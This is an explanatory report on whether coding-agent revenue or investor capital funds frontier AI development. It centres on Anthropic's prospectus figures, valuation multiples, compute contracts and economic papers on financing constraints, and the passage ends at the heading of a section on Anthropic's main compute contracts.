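# Customer Revenue and Investor Capital as Funding for Autonomous AI

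## How AI developers are funded, and what it means for revenue to be a binding input

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Many of the products they now build are agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, running tools and checking results as it goes. Coding revenue is what businesses pay for agents that write, test and change software, whether by subscription, by usage or through another company's tool.

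The same developers also take money from investors, lenders and parent companies, so it is not obvious how much their work depends on coding customers. An input is binding if cutting it would reduce development because nothing else would fully replace it. Whether coding revenue is binding depends on what the money buys and who would replace it if it stopped.

### What a developer buys, and who pays

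AI developers spend most of their money on computing and people. Development compute is used for research, experiments and training future models, while serving compute runs existing models for customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, has split spending into these categories for Anthropic and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

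| | Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5bn | $53m | $27m |
| Total expenses | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |
| Development compute | $4.1bn (42%) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
| Serving compute | $2.7bn (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9bn, including all other costs (30%) | $48m (15%) | $72m (23%) |
| Other | – | $86m (27%) | $48m (15%) |

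The Chinese figures come from listing documents. The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's own projections and probably understates costs. It implies a loss of $5.2 billion, whereas *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) gives an operating loss above $8 billion from the company's prospectus. The two measures of loss differ, which may explain part of the gap.

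Development compute covers far more than training the models that customers eventually use. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's development compute spending in 2024. It puts the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, over periods between mid-2024 and September 2025. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models that were never released. If a loss of revenue leaves a developer short of money, it can drop experiments a few at a time, so even a modest shortfall can slow research without any model being cancelled.

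Serving compute, by contrast, grows with sales. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers will want it, so they risk eroding their margin by buying too much or losing customers to rivals by buying too little. But much of the hardware can be used for both research and serving customers, so developers can shift chips between the two.

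AI developers get some of their money from customers. A developer inside a larger group, such as Google DeepMind, can also draw on the profits of its parent company's other businesses. The rest is outside capital: venture funds, sovereign funds (state-owned investment funds), technology companies, stock markets and debt. These sources can overlap, because a parent company may itself use outside capital. A June 2026 item in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, the group would need savings or outside capital to cover the difference.

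Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue can differ widely when a company is growing quickly. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue scales recent sales up to a full year, so it estimates pace rather than counting money received. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Anthropic's recognised revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at just over $11.5 billion, or $46 billion a year at that pace, against a July run rate of more than $65 billion. Both figures may be right, although Morningstar's analyst notes that outsiders do not know how Anthropic tracks its run rate.

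Recognised revenue is also not always comparable across companies. According to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic books the full amount that customers pay through Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and lists the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing cost. A rival that booked only its own share would show less revenue on identical sales but have the same cash left for research. The source of a figure also matters. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which showed revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, were audited but reached the public through a journalist, so Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats them as reported rather than filed.

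### The yearly budget and the one-dollar test

A developer's year fits into one line:

development spending = revenue − serving and other costs + cash drawn down + new equity + new debt

Development spending here means development compute and research staff. Cash drawn down is negative in a year when the company adds to its savings. Money from a parent can go under new equity, since the parent puts it into a business that it owns and expects no fixed repayment. (Strictly, the revenue term should be cash received, which differs from recognised revenue when customers pay early or late.)

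The line is an accounting identity, so it holds for every developer in every year and cannot establish cause and effect. That requires knowing how the other terms change when one of them does. A simple test is how much development spending would fall if coding revenue fell by one dollar.

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of serving and other costs. It draws $1 billion from savings, raises $3 billion of new equity and $2 billion of new debt, and spends the resulting $10 billion on development. Its coding revenue then falls by $2 billion, while serving and other costs initially do not change.

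| $ billions | Before | Investors fill the gap | Only the cash goes | Investors also withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Serving and other costs | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Cash drawn down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New equity | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| New debt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Development spending | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Fall per dollar of lost revenue | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An answer near 0 means that coding revenue is not binding, because someone else would have supplied the money. An answer of about 1 means that the developer loses only the customer's money. An answer above 1 means that the developer also loses some outside capital with each dollar of lost revenue, so coding customers affect its funding by more than the amount they pay.

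The middle case is too harsh for most developers because it holds costs fixed, while a company that loses a customer no longer has to serve that customer. Epoch AI uses a reported gross margin of 40% for Anthropic in 2025, which means serving customers cost about 60 cents per dollar of sales. If the developer can return the freed capacity or use it for research, losing a dollar of sales reduces the development budget by about 40 cents, with financing unchanged. The budget loses the whole dollar only if the chips sit idle and the developer still has to pay for them. Contracts that require such payments are common. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has infrastructure deals worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of them by value.

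The answer also depends on how far revenue falls and for how long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts about $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. On those figures, a fall of $10 billion a year would take more than a decade to exhaust the cash if nothing else drew on it. But the company must also pay for the computing it has agreed to buy, and Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup that spending. The same developer could therefore score close to 0 on the first lost dollar and well above 1 in a collapse, a difference that a single number for the effect of coding revenue would hide.

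### How revenue reaches the research budget

Cash is the obvious thing customers provide to AI developers, and also the easiest to replace, because a dollar invested by a sovereign fund buys the same chips as a dollar a bank spends on software.

Revenue also gives investors evidence, since they cannot inspect next year's model before funding it but can see whether companies pay for this year's and come back. If investors value a developer at 20 times its yearly revenue and it sells 5% of itself each year, it raises one dollar of new equity for every dollar of revenue. Losing a dollar of sales then reduces its funding by two dollars, before any saving on serving costs. These numbers are invented and no investor applies a multiple so mechanically, but similar reactions do occur. Prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% in October 2026 on news that its quarterly revenue had grown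 45% to $16.8 billion, a slower pace than before, as Mowshowitz recounts. At the valuation of $1.8 to $2 trillion that Tully gives, that is a drop of more than $70 billion, or over four times the quarter's revenue.

Lenders and suppliers rely on revenue as backing, and expected revenue matters more to them than past revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind chips and data centres intended for Anthropic, under a programme that the company announced when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion. The borrowers are separate companies that own or build the equipment and will repay their lenders mostly from what Anthropic pays to use it. Anthropic's own budget therefore shows computing bills in later years rather than new debt. A fall in coding revenue would affect these arrangements late, by raising doubts about whether Anthropic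 could keep paying. Google and the chipmaker Broadcom have agreed to absorb part of the loss if the payments stop.

The last route is that what customers pay for can influence what a developer builds, even if total spending stays the same. If coding customers left and investors replaced every dollar, the developer might still move researchers from software agents to something else. Evidence on this is thin. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's video model Hailuo took about 40% of the company's final-training compute in 2025 while bringing in 32.7% of its revenue. That fits the idea that training follows sales, but their estimate for Hailuo ranges from $5 million to $51 million. They also defend it partly by assuming that training money tends to follow commercial importance, so it cannot count as independent support. This route could matter a good deal for autonomous agents, because progress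 on them could slow sharply even with a score of 0 on the one-dollar test.

### Does the source of money matter? Three papers

Economists have debated a general version of this question since the 1950s. *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (Modigliani and Miller, 1958) argues that a project is worth undertaking if, together with its financing, it raises the market value of the firm's shares. In the paper's idealised market, the way a firm raises money does not change its total value, because that value depends on the income its assets will produce, not on how owners and lenders divide the claims to it. Keeping profits is therefore equivalent to issuing shares that the existing owners buy in full. The magazine CFO lists the conditions as perfect markets, no taxes and no bankruptcy costs. The original argument also assumes that investors agree on the expected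 return.

For an AI developer, this implies that losing a dollar of customer revenue would not reduce development spending. If the next model is worth more than it costs, outside investors will fund it when customers do not. This result assumes that the project's prospects stay the same. If revenue falls because agents are worth less, development should shrink even in a perfect market, and the shortage of cash would not be the cause.

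Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, doubted that outside money is a perfect substitute for a firm's own. Selling shares incurs fees, and American tax law had long favoured retained profits over new issues. They put most weight on a third reason, which is that managers know more about their projects than investors do. Investors who cannot tell good firms from bad will offer a price based on the average firm, and a good firm may skip the investment rather than sell its shares too cheaply.

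Fazzari and colleagues studied American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984, sorted by how much of their profit they paid out in dividends. Investment tracked cash flow most closely in the firms that paid out least. This is the pattern to expect if outside money costs much more than a firm's own profits, because firms that already keep almost all their profits have no other cheap source of funds when cash flow falls. If outside money were nearly as cheap, any firm could raise funds in a lean year, and dividend habits would have little bearing on investment. The result held under three standard models of investment, one of which controls for the firm's prospects with Tobin's Q (the stock-market value of a firm relative to the cost of its assets).

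In *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997), Kaplan and Zingales read the annual reports of the 49 low-dividend firms for each year. They judged that the firm could have invested more in 85% of the firm-years. The sample included Hewlett-Packard, which had growing cash balances and a stated policy of financing itself. The firms with the easiest access to money showed the strongest link between cash flow and investment, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier interpretation.

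A short model in the same paper explains how that can happen, and it happens to contain the one-dollar test. A firm invests an amount I, using internal funds W and outside funds E = I − W. Investment returns F(I). Outside funds carry an extra cost C(E, k), where k stands for how wary investors are. The firm maximises F(I) − C(E, k) − I, so it invests until the return on the last dollar equals that dollar plus the extra cost of raising it. The effect of one more dollar of internal funds is then

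dI/dW = C₁₁ / (C₁₁ − F₁₁)

where C₁₁ measures how fast outside money gets dearer as the firm raises more of it, and F₁₁, which is negative, measures how fast returns fall as the firm invests more. In a perfect market C₁₁ is zero and so is the answer. Suppose instead that each extra billion from outside raises the marginal cost of funds by 1 percentage point, and each extra billion of investment lowers the marginal return by 3 points. Then a lost dollar cuts investment by 1/(1 + 3), or 25 cents. A firm with plenty of money may have pushed investment to a stretch where returns fall slowly. F₁₁ is small there, and the same lost dollar does more. This is why a strong response to cash flow is no measure of how desperate a firm is.

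In this model the answer never exceeds 1, because k stays put when internal funds fall. That is the assumption to question for AI developers, whose revenue is also their best advertisement to investors. Let k depend on W, let θ stand for the quality of the firm's opportunities, and let that move with W as well. The same algebra gives

dI/dW = (C₁₁ − C₁₂·k′ + F₁θ·θ′) / (C₁₁ − F₁₁)

The first term in the numerator is the cash effect. The second is the change in investors' terms. More revenue makes investors less wary, so k′ is negative and the term adds to the total. The third is the change in what the investment is worth. If the second and third terms are large enough, the result exceeds 1.

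Observers disagree about how expensive outside money is for AI developers today. Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the AI-cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. Both could be right, since loan terms depend heavily on who backs the borrower. In the chip financing that Epoch AI studied, the largest block of debt, which had Broadcom's support, paid 5.75% interest, while debt without that support paid 8.5%. The unsupported debt also had lower priority for repayment, so the 2.75-point difference overstates the value of the guarantee alone. Still, the difference is rare direct evidence of the extra cost of outside money that Modigliani and Miller assumed away, and it does not look large enough to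 stop a developer that expects its next model to be very profitable.

### Why customers and investors are hard to tell apart

Cash flow and investment could rise together, as in the 1988 result, because both follow good prospects. *Working capital and fixed investment*, by Fazzari and Petersen, addresses this objection by examining working capital, such as stocks of goods and unpaid customer bills, which also ties up a firm's money. They reasoned that if a firm's money is limited, putting more of it into working capital leaves less for machinery, and they found the expected negative relationship between the two.

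The same difficulty is more severe for AI developers. A better coding agent attracts customers, and the growth in customers attracts investors. Developers then spend more on development, which produces a better agent. According to Epoch AI's summaries, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its revenue and fundraising also rose sharply over that period. A chart of all three would show a strong correlation, and it would look much the same whether the answer to the one-dollar test were 0 or 2.

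Timing is limited evidence of whether revenue is a binding input. Lenders assembled much of the money for Anthropic's chips and data centres in early 2026, before its revenue jumped, so the capital cannot have been a response to sales already made. But those lenders were betting on later sales, and most of them wanted a guarantor. The working-capital approach does not fully apply here either. Compute used to serve customers competes with compute used for development, and Axios reported in April 2026 that paying Anthropic customers were running into usage limits and outages. But the shortage was of server capacity, not money, even if more money would eventually have bought more capacity.

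The clearest evidence would come from an event that removed coding revenue without changing the quality of the agents. Such events are rare, so the next best approach is to compare developers that fund similar work from different sources. If companies with few coding customers build comparable agents at comparable scale, coding revenue cannot be indispensable everywhere. Computing estimates for the end of 2025 suggest that it is not. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI, which was spending far more than it earned, had perhaps slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind, which is funded by its parent company. Anthropic, whose growth was largely funded by coding customers, almost certainly had much less than OpenAI. In China, six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch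 AI, yet they continue to train models.

Only a handful of developers can be compared, and they differ in many ways besides funding. Even the estimates of computing power are uncertain for developers owned by larger companies. Google DeepMind could have anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip), because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its machines between DeepMind and its other businesses.

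A more serious problem is that the developers are not independent of one another. A venture fund may back a laboratory without revenue because it has seen what Anthropic earns from programmers, and Google may spend more on agents for the same reason. Laboratories that trail the leaders can also learn from models that other companies' customers helped pay for. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train its own. Comparing companies can therefore show that one developer would survive losing its coding customers while its rivals kept theirs, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if all of them lost those customers at once.

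## Anthropic: growth paid for largely by coding customers

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, sells access to its Claude models, mostly to businesses. Payments from customers covered about a tenth of its costs in 2024 and all of them in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic published detailed accounts in its Form S-1, the registration document an American company must file before selling shares to the public. It filed the form on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later.

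### Revenue from 2023 to late 2026

Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese account of the prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. The quarterly figures below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research page for investors. Figures for the first, second and fourth quarters of 2025 are calculated by subtraction, using published totals and growth rates. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

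| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $376m | – |
| Q2 2025 | $787m | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1,382m | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2,040m | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4,731m | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11,555m | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16,956m | 47% |

Anthropic's growth rate declined through 2025, then more than doubled in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter it fell back to its level at the end of 2025, but from a starting point more than eight times as large.

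In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) estimate that the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. One explanation they offer is that coding agents became good enough for serious work around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare this with the launch of ChatGPT, which increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold before growth slowed to a tripling in 2024. If the comparison holds, the surge from coding agents should also fade unless agents cross another threshold, such as handling large projects or automating other office work. The third-quarter figures, published after their article, are consistent with a temporary surge, but one quarter is limited evidence.

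Anthropic attributes part of the slowdown to lower prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain little of the fall from 144%. Mowshowitz puts more weight on users' dislike of several Claude releases, the Fable model's problems over data retention, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Some observers also blame the summer season. Anthropic still spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which cost it much more than capacity reserved years ahead. This suggests it was short of machines rather than customers or money.

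Sacra estimates that the run rate rose 23% in three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Growth had slowed again, but at that pace revenue would still more than double in a year.

### How much of the revenue comes from coding

No published figure gives coding's share of Anthropic's revenue, so any percentage is an estimate. The clearest disclosure is about Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, which it released as a research preview in February 2025. Claude Code's run-rate revenue reached $1 billion late that year, six months after its full release. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, which would make Claude Code about 11% of that.

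That share understates revenue from coding as a whole, because many programmers use Claude inside another company's tool. The tool's maker pays Anthropic, and the payment is not counted as Claude Code revenue. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that two customers, whom Reuters did not name, supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $1.1 billion. If both make coding tools, their payments and Claude Code together made up about a third of the year's revenue. Anthropic has since become somewhat less dependent on single buyers. Its five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%.

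Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that non-coding users of the Enterprise plan spend an average of less than $75 a month. At that rate, Anthropic would need nearly 38 million of them to produce half of its third-quarter revenue. Deloitte, one of the largest known buyers, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If each spent $75 a month, they would bring in about $106 million a quarter, less than 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

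Coding agents cost more per person because one task can involve reading a large body of code, editing files and running tests, with a charge for each call to the model. Usage charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest. This split doesn't measure coding revenue, because usage charges include what law firms, banks and customer-service companies pay to run their own products on Claude, and programmers also buy subscriptions.

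The sudden acceleration in early 2026 gives another rough estimate of coding's share of revenue. If revenue had kept growing at its average pace during 2025, about 76% a quarter, it would have reached $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the slower pace of late 2025, it would have reached $6.6 billion. Actual revenue exceeded these figures by $5.9 billion and $10.4 billion, or 35% and 61% of the quarter's total. If coding agents caused the whole acceleration, all of that excess is coding revenue, and so is some of the remaining revenue. If other uses also began growing faster at the same time, the estimate is too high. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026, gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same stage, but office users spend little, which limits how much it can have contributed.

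A defensible range for coding's share of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 is one third to three-quarters, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion in the third quarter. A share above half seems more likely than not. A share much above three-quarters is hard to believe, because InterCapital puts business customers at about 85% of revenue, so even a three-quarters share would mean that coding made up nearly nine-tenths of what they pay. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) does not give a share either, but it lists the reliance on enterprise coding as a risk. If that market stops growing or splits among specialised tools, Anthropic's revenue base would narrow before the company had time to diversify.

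Many contracts also let these customers cut usage or stop with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had just earned in a single quarter.

### What customers paid for and what investors paid for

Operating expenses include research, staff, sales and the cost of serving customers, so comparing revenue with them shows how much of the company's total spending its customers covered.

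| Period | Revenue | Operating expenses | Expenses covered by revenue | Compute and infrastructure, included in expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.4bn | $3.4bn | 11% | about $2.4bn |
| 2025 | $4.6bn | $12.6bn | 36% | $7.3bn |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7bn | $6.4bn | 74% | $3.4bn |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | $10.6bn | 109% | $5.6bn |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | 97% | $9.9bn |

The third-quarter loss of $567 million is smaller than a single item in the accounts, a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations that used no cash. In cash terms, Anthropic's operations consumed $2 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and produced $6.6 billion in the same months of 2026, after paying for research. (The net losses in the headlines, $104 billion for those nine months, consist mostly of accounting charges on notes that convert into shares. The charges grew because the company became more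 valuable.)

The operating cash flow figure looks better than it otherwise would because it excludes spending on equipment and because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Paying in shares shifts some of the cost of research to existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. Share-based pay and the donation charges together came to roughly $5.4 billion over the nine months, judging by the gap between the company's reported and adjusted results.

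Splitting the spending between development and serving is harder because the published figures conflict. For the first half of 2026, Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and computing and infrastructure for research and development at $9.7 billion. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts computing for all purposes at less than $9 billion for the same period. The $9.7 billion probably covers the entire research budget, including salaries. If all of the $2.4 billion went on computing, that leaves about $6.5 billion for development compute.

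On Kahn's figures, Anthropic's cost of serving rose by 135% in a year while its revenue rose fourteenfold, so the cost per dollar of sales fell from about 88 cents to about 15 cents. By the one-dollar test, a lost dollar of sales therefore now takes about 85 cents from the development budget, up from about 40 cents based on Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's 2025 margin. The loss is smaller for sales through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, because Anthropic also stops paying the cloud company's share.

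Investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and the company still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Since its founding, it had therefore used less than $10 billion of outside money to cover spending beyond what customers paid for. It held $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, and its cash grew by $111 billion over the next six months, with operations supplying $3.9 billion of the increase. These figures imply that investors had paid for about $13 billion of spending by the end of 2025, or somewhat less if equipment purchases were large in early 2026.

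That $13 billion, together with a few billion dollars from early customers, paid for every Claude model up to and including Opus 4.5, and for Claude Code. Coding customers' payments in 2025 helped, but investors financed most of the work that created the product those customers now buy. Coding customers have financed nearly all of the work since then. The far larger sum that investors supplied in 2026 has mostly stayed in the bank, where it reassures the suppliers to whom Anthropic owes years of computing payments.

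At the end of September, Anthropic held enough cash to maintain its third-quarter spending for almost two years without any revenue. By that calculation, its spending in late 2026 did not depend on coding revenue. But the calculation leaves out the increase in computing bills that Anthropic has already agreed to, and investors might never have supplied the cash to a company with few customers.

### Valuation and revenue

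Whether investors would have done so depends partly on how they valued the company. The table compares each valuation with two revenue figures. The older figure is based on the last full quarter before the deal closed, multiplied by four. The newer one is based on the quarter in which the deal took place, which investors could see only in part. For March 2025, the older figure is instead the run rate at the end of 2024, and for November 2026, the newer one is instead Sacra's estimate for the end of October.

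| Date | Valuation | Earlier revenue, per year | Multiple | Revenue at the time, per year | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5bn | $1.0bn | 62 | $1.5bn | 41 |
| September 2025 | $183bn | $3.1bn | 58 | $5.5bn | 33 |
| February 2026 | $380bn | $8.2bn | 47 | $18.9bn | 20 |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $18.9bn | 51 | $46.2bn | 21 |
| November 2026 (IPO) | $1,500bn | $67.8bn | 22 | $80bn | 19 |

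Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose sixfold while its current revenue rose more than twelvefold, so the multiple halved. After that, the valuation stayed at about 20 times current revenue. Multiples based on revenue from a quarter earlier stayed near 50 until May because the company was growing so fast that those revenue figures were badly out of date. When growth slowed in the third quarter, the two multiples converged.

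The share sale in November was a large test of whether slower growth would deter investors. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78 and sold 980 million of them instead of 825 million. The company's own proceeds were about $79.4 billion. Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock. Krudy (2026), however, in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, quotes Will Hobbs of the investment manager Brooks Macdonald, who thought the $1.5 trillion valuation too high given how little anyone knows about the size of the market and how well Anthropic can defend its position. The valuation was also below the $1.8 to $2 trillion that Tully had given in October.

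These deals also give a rough estimate of how much outside capital comes with each dollar of revenue. In February, Anthropic raised $30 billion when its revenue was running at $18.9 billion a year, or $1.59 for each dollar of annual revenue. In May it raised $1.41 per dollar, and in November $1.32, counting the strategic partners. If the link between revenue and capital raised were fully causal, losing a dollar of annual revenue would reduce Anthropic's next share sale by more than a dollar. Its score on the one-dollar test would then be above 2, as long as it needed the equity in order to spend. However, the link is unlikely to be fully causal, and in 2026 Anthropic did not need the equity for current spending.

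### Did revenue bring in the capital?

Revenue may have persuaded investors to fund Anthropic, or better models may have attracted both investors and customers. The early history favours the second explanation. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, in a round led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, to pay for research into reliable AI systems. Amazon agreed to invest $6.2 billion through convertible notes in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic's combined revenue for the two years was under $500 million. Sales cannot explain either investment. Amazon also had another motive because it sells computing to Anthropic, as do Google and several later investors. A supplier that invests in its customer gets back part of the money as orders, and may accept terms that a pension fund would refuse.

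It is harder to tell whether investors in the February 2026 round were betting on the models or responding to sales. They valued Anthropic at 47 times the revenue of the last finished quarter, which suggests a bet on the models. But the round closed on February 12, halfway through a quarter in which revenue more than doubled, and investors in a private company usually see recent sales. Customers and investors were reacting within weeks of each other to the same product, Opus 4.5, which was only a few months old.

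The third quarter is more useful because the models and the sales both disappointed. Mowshowitz says the price fell only about 4% in prediction markets because people already knew Claude had lost ground to its rivals. If he is right, investors were judging the models directly and had lowered their valuation of the company before they saw the accounts. But the revenue figure still moved the price, so investors learned something from it that they had not learned from using the models.

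The steady multiple since February suggests that investors do respond to revenue. An investor who cared only about model quality would have no particular reason to pay about 20 times revenue in February, May and November, while revenue quadrupled. The simplest explanation is that investors treat revenue as their best measure of how useful the models are. The two readings would then be less opposed than they look, since investors would want quality and use revenue to judge it. A fall in revenue for some unrelated reason, such as a price war, could also drive away capital even if the models had not become worse.

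The price cuts in the third quarter are a small example of this. They cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue that quarter, or $2.4 billion a year, without making Claude any less capable. At 20 times revenue, that should have reduced Anthropic's value by $48 billion. Nobody can separate this effect from everything else that moved the valuation, and cheaper models may bring in more usage later. A bigger shock would be easier to see, but none has happened yet.

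Investors would probably have funded Anthropic through 2025 with little coding revenue, because they largely did. They seem less likely to have supplied the 2026 money without it. Anthropic took in more than $100 billion of outside capital in six months, then added the proceeds of one of the largest share sales in history. Backers of a research laboratory with $400 million of sales had never supplied close to those amounts. Some of the new money came from sovereign funds and suppliers with their own reasons to invest, but a $1.5 trillion valuation seems unattainable without tens of billions of dollars in sales. The slowdown also suggests that investors tolerate considerable disappointment as long as revenue is still growing.

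### The case for using AI to build AI

Anthropic would have a reason to build coding agents even if it didn't sell them, because it uses them for its own research. PitchBook reports that more than 80% of the company's production code goes through Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. The French technology site LeMagIT reports in the headline of *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, which also depends on choosing good experiments and having machines to run them on.

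Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, at the centre of Anthropic's business. In his account, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Rijo reports that the November amendment added a passage on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for matching safety measures to what its models can do. In it, Anthropic tells investors that it may "imminently" meet the policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

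A company selling shares at 20 times revenue benefits if investors believe its research is about to speed up, so the business plan deserves some scepticism. The passage in the amendment is more credible because it appears among the risks and because meeting the definition would bring extra safety requirements.

This motive makes it less likely that Anthropic would move its researchers to other work if coding customers left, because it would still want the product. But it would have less income to pay for computing. An agent that works on Anthropic's own research earns nothing directly and occupies chips that could be serving customers. In Huxiu's summary of the prospectus, the loop that improves Claude and the loop that funds research both start from growing use of the product, so even by Anthropic's own account, the improvement depends on customers.

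Revenue could become more important if AI researchers found good uses for more computing. In the earlier example based on Kaplan and Zingales's model, returns fell by 3 percentage points for each extra billion invested, and a lost dollar cut investment by 25 cents. If the new uses meant that returns fell by only 1 point instead, a lost dollar would cut investment by 50 cents.

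## Anthropic's compute contracts: promises that depend on future sales

A data centre takes a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to reserve computing capacity long before it knows how many customers will use it. Ward (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* that Anthropic's purchase and lease contracts had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, 2026, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic held a small part of that sum in cash, and the rest has to come from future sales or investors.

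### How a developer reserves capacity

In the simplest arrangement, a cloud purchase, a company such as Google builds the data centre, owns the chips and rents computing to the developer for several years. In return for reserving the capacity, the cloud company usually wants a minimum payment. Under take-or-pay terms, the developer owes that minimum whether or not it uses the machines. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, so if it spends only $90 billion by then, it will owe another $31.3 billion.

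A chip lease involves more companies. Epoch AI traced one that covers more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, borrows from investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the loans. The investors lend the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the chips that secure it. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on most of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

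Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to construct buildings for the chips. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the finished space and supply it to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Anthropic borrows nothing in either arrangement, but the lenders are relying on its promise to pay future rent.

Anthropic wants more arrangements of this second kind. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres while Anthropic leases the computing. Anthropic aims to depend less on cloud companies that also sell competing models. The leases add up to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

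### The main contracts

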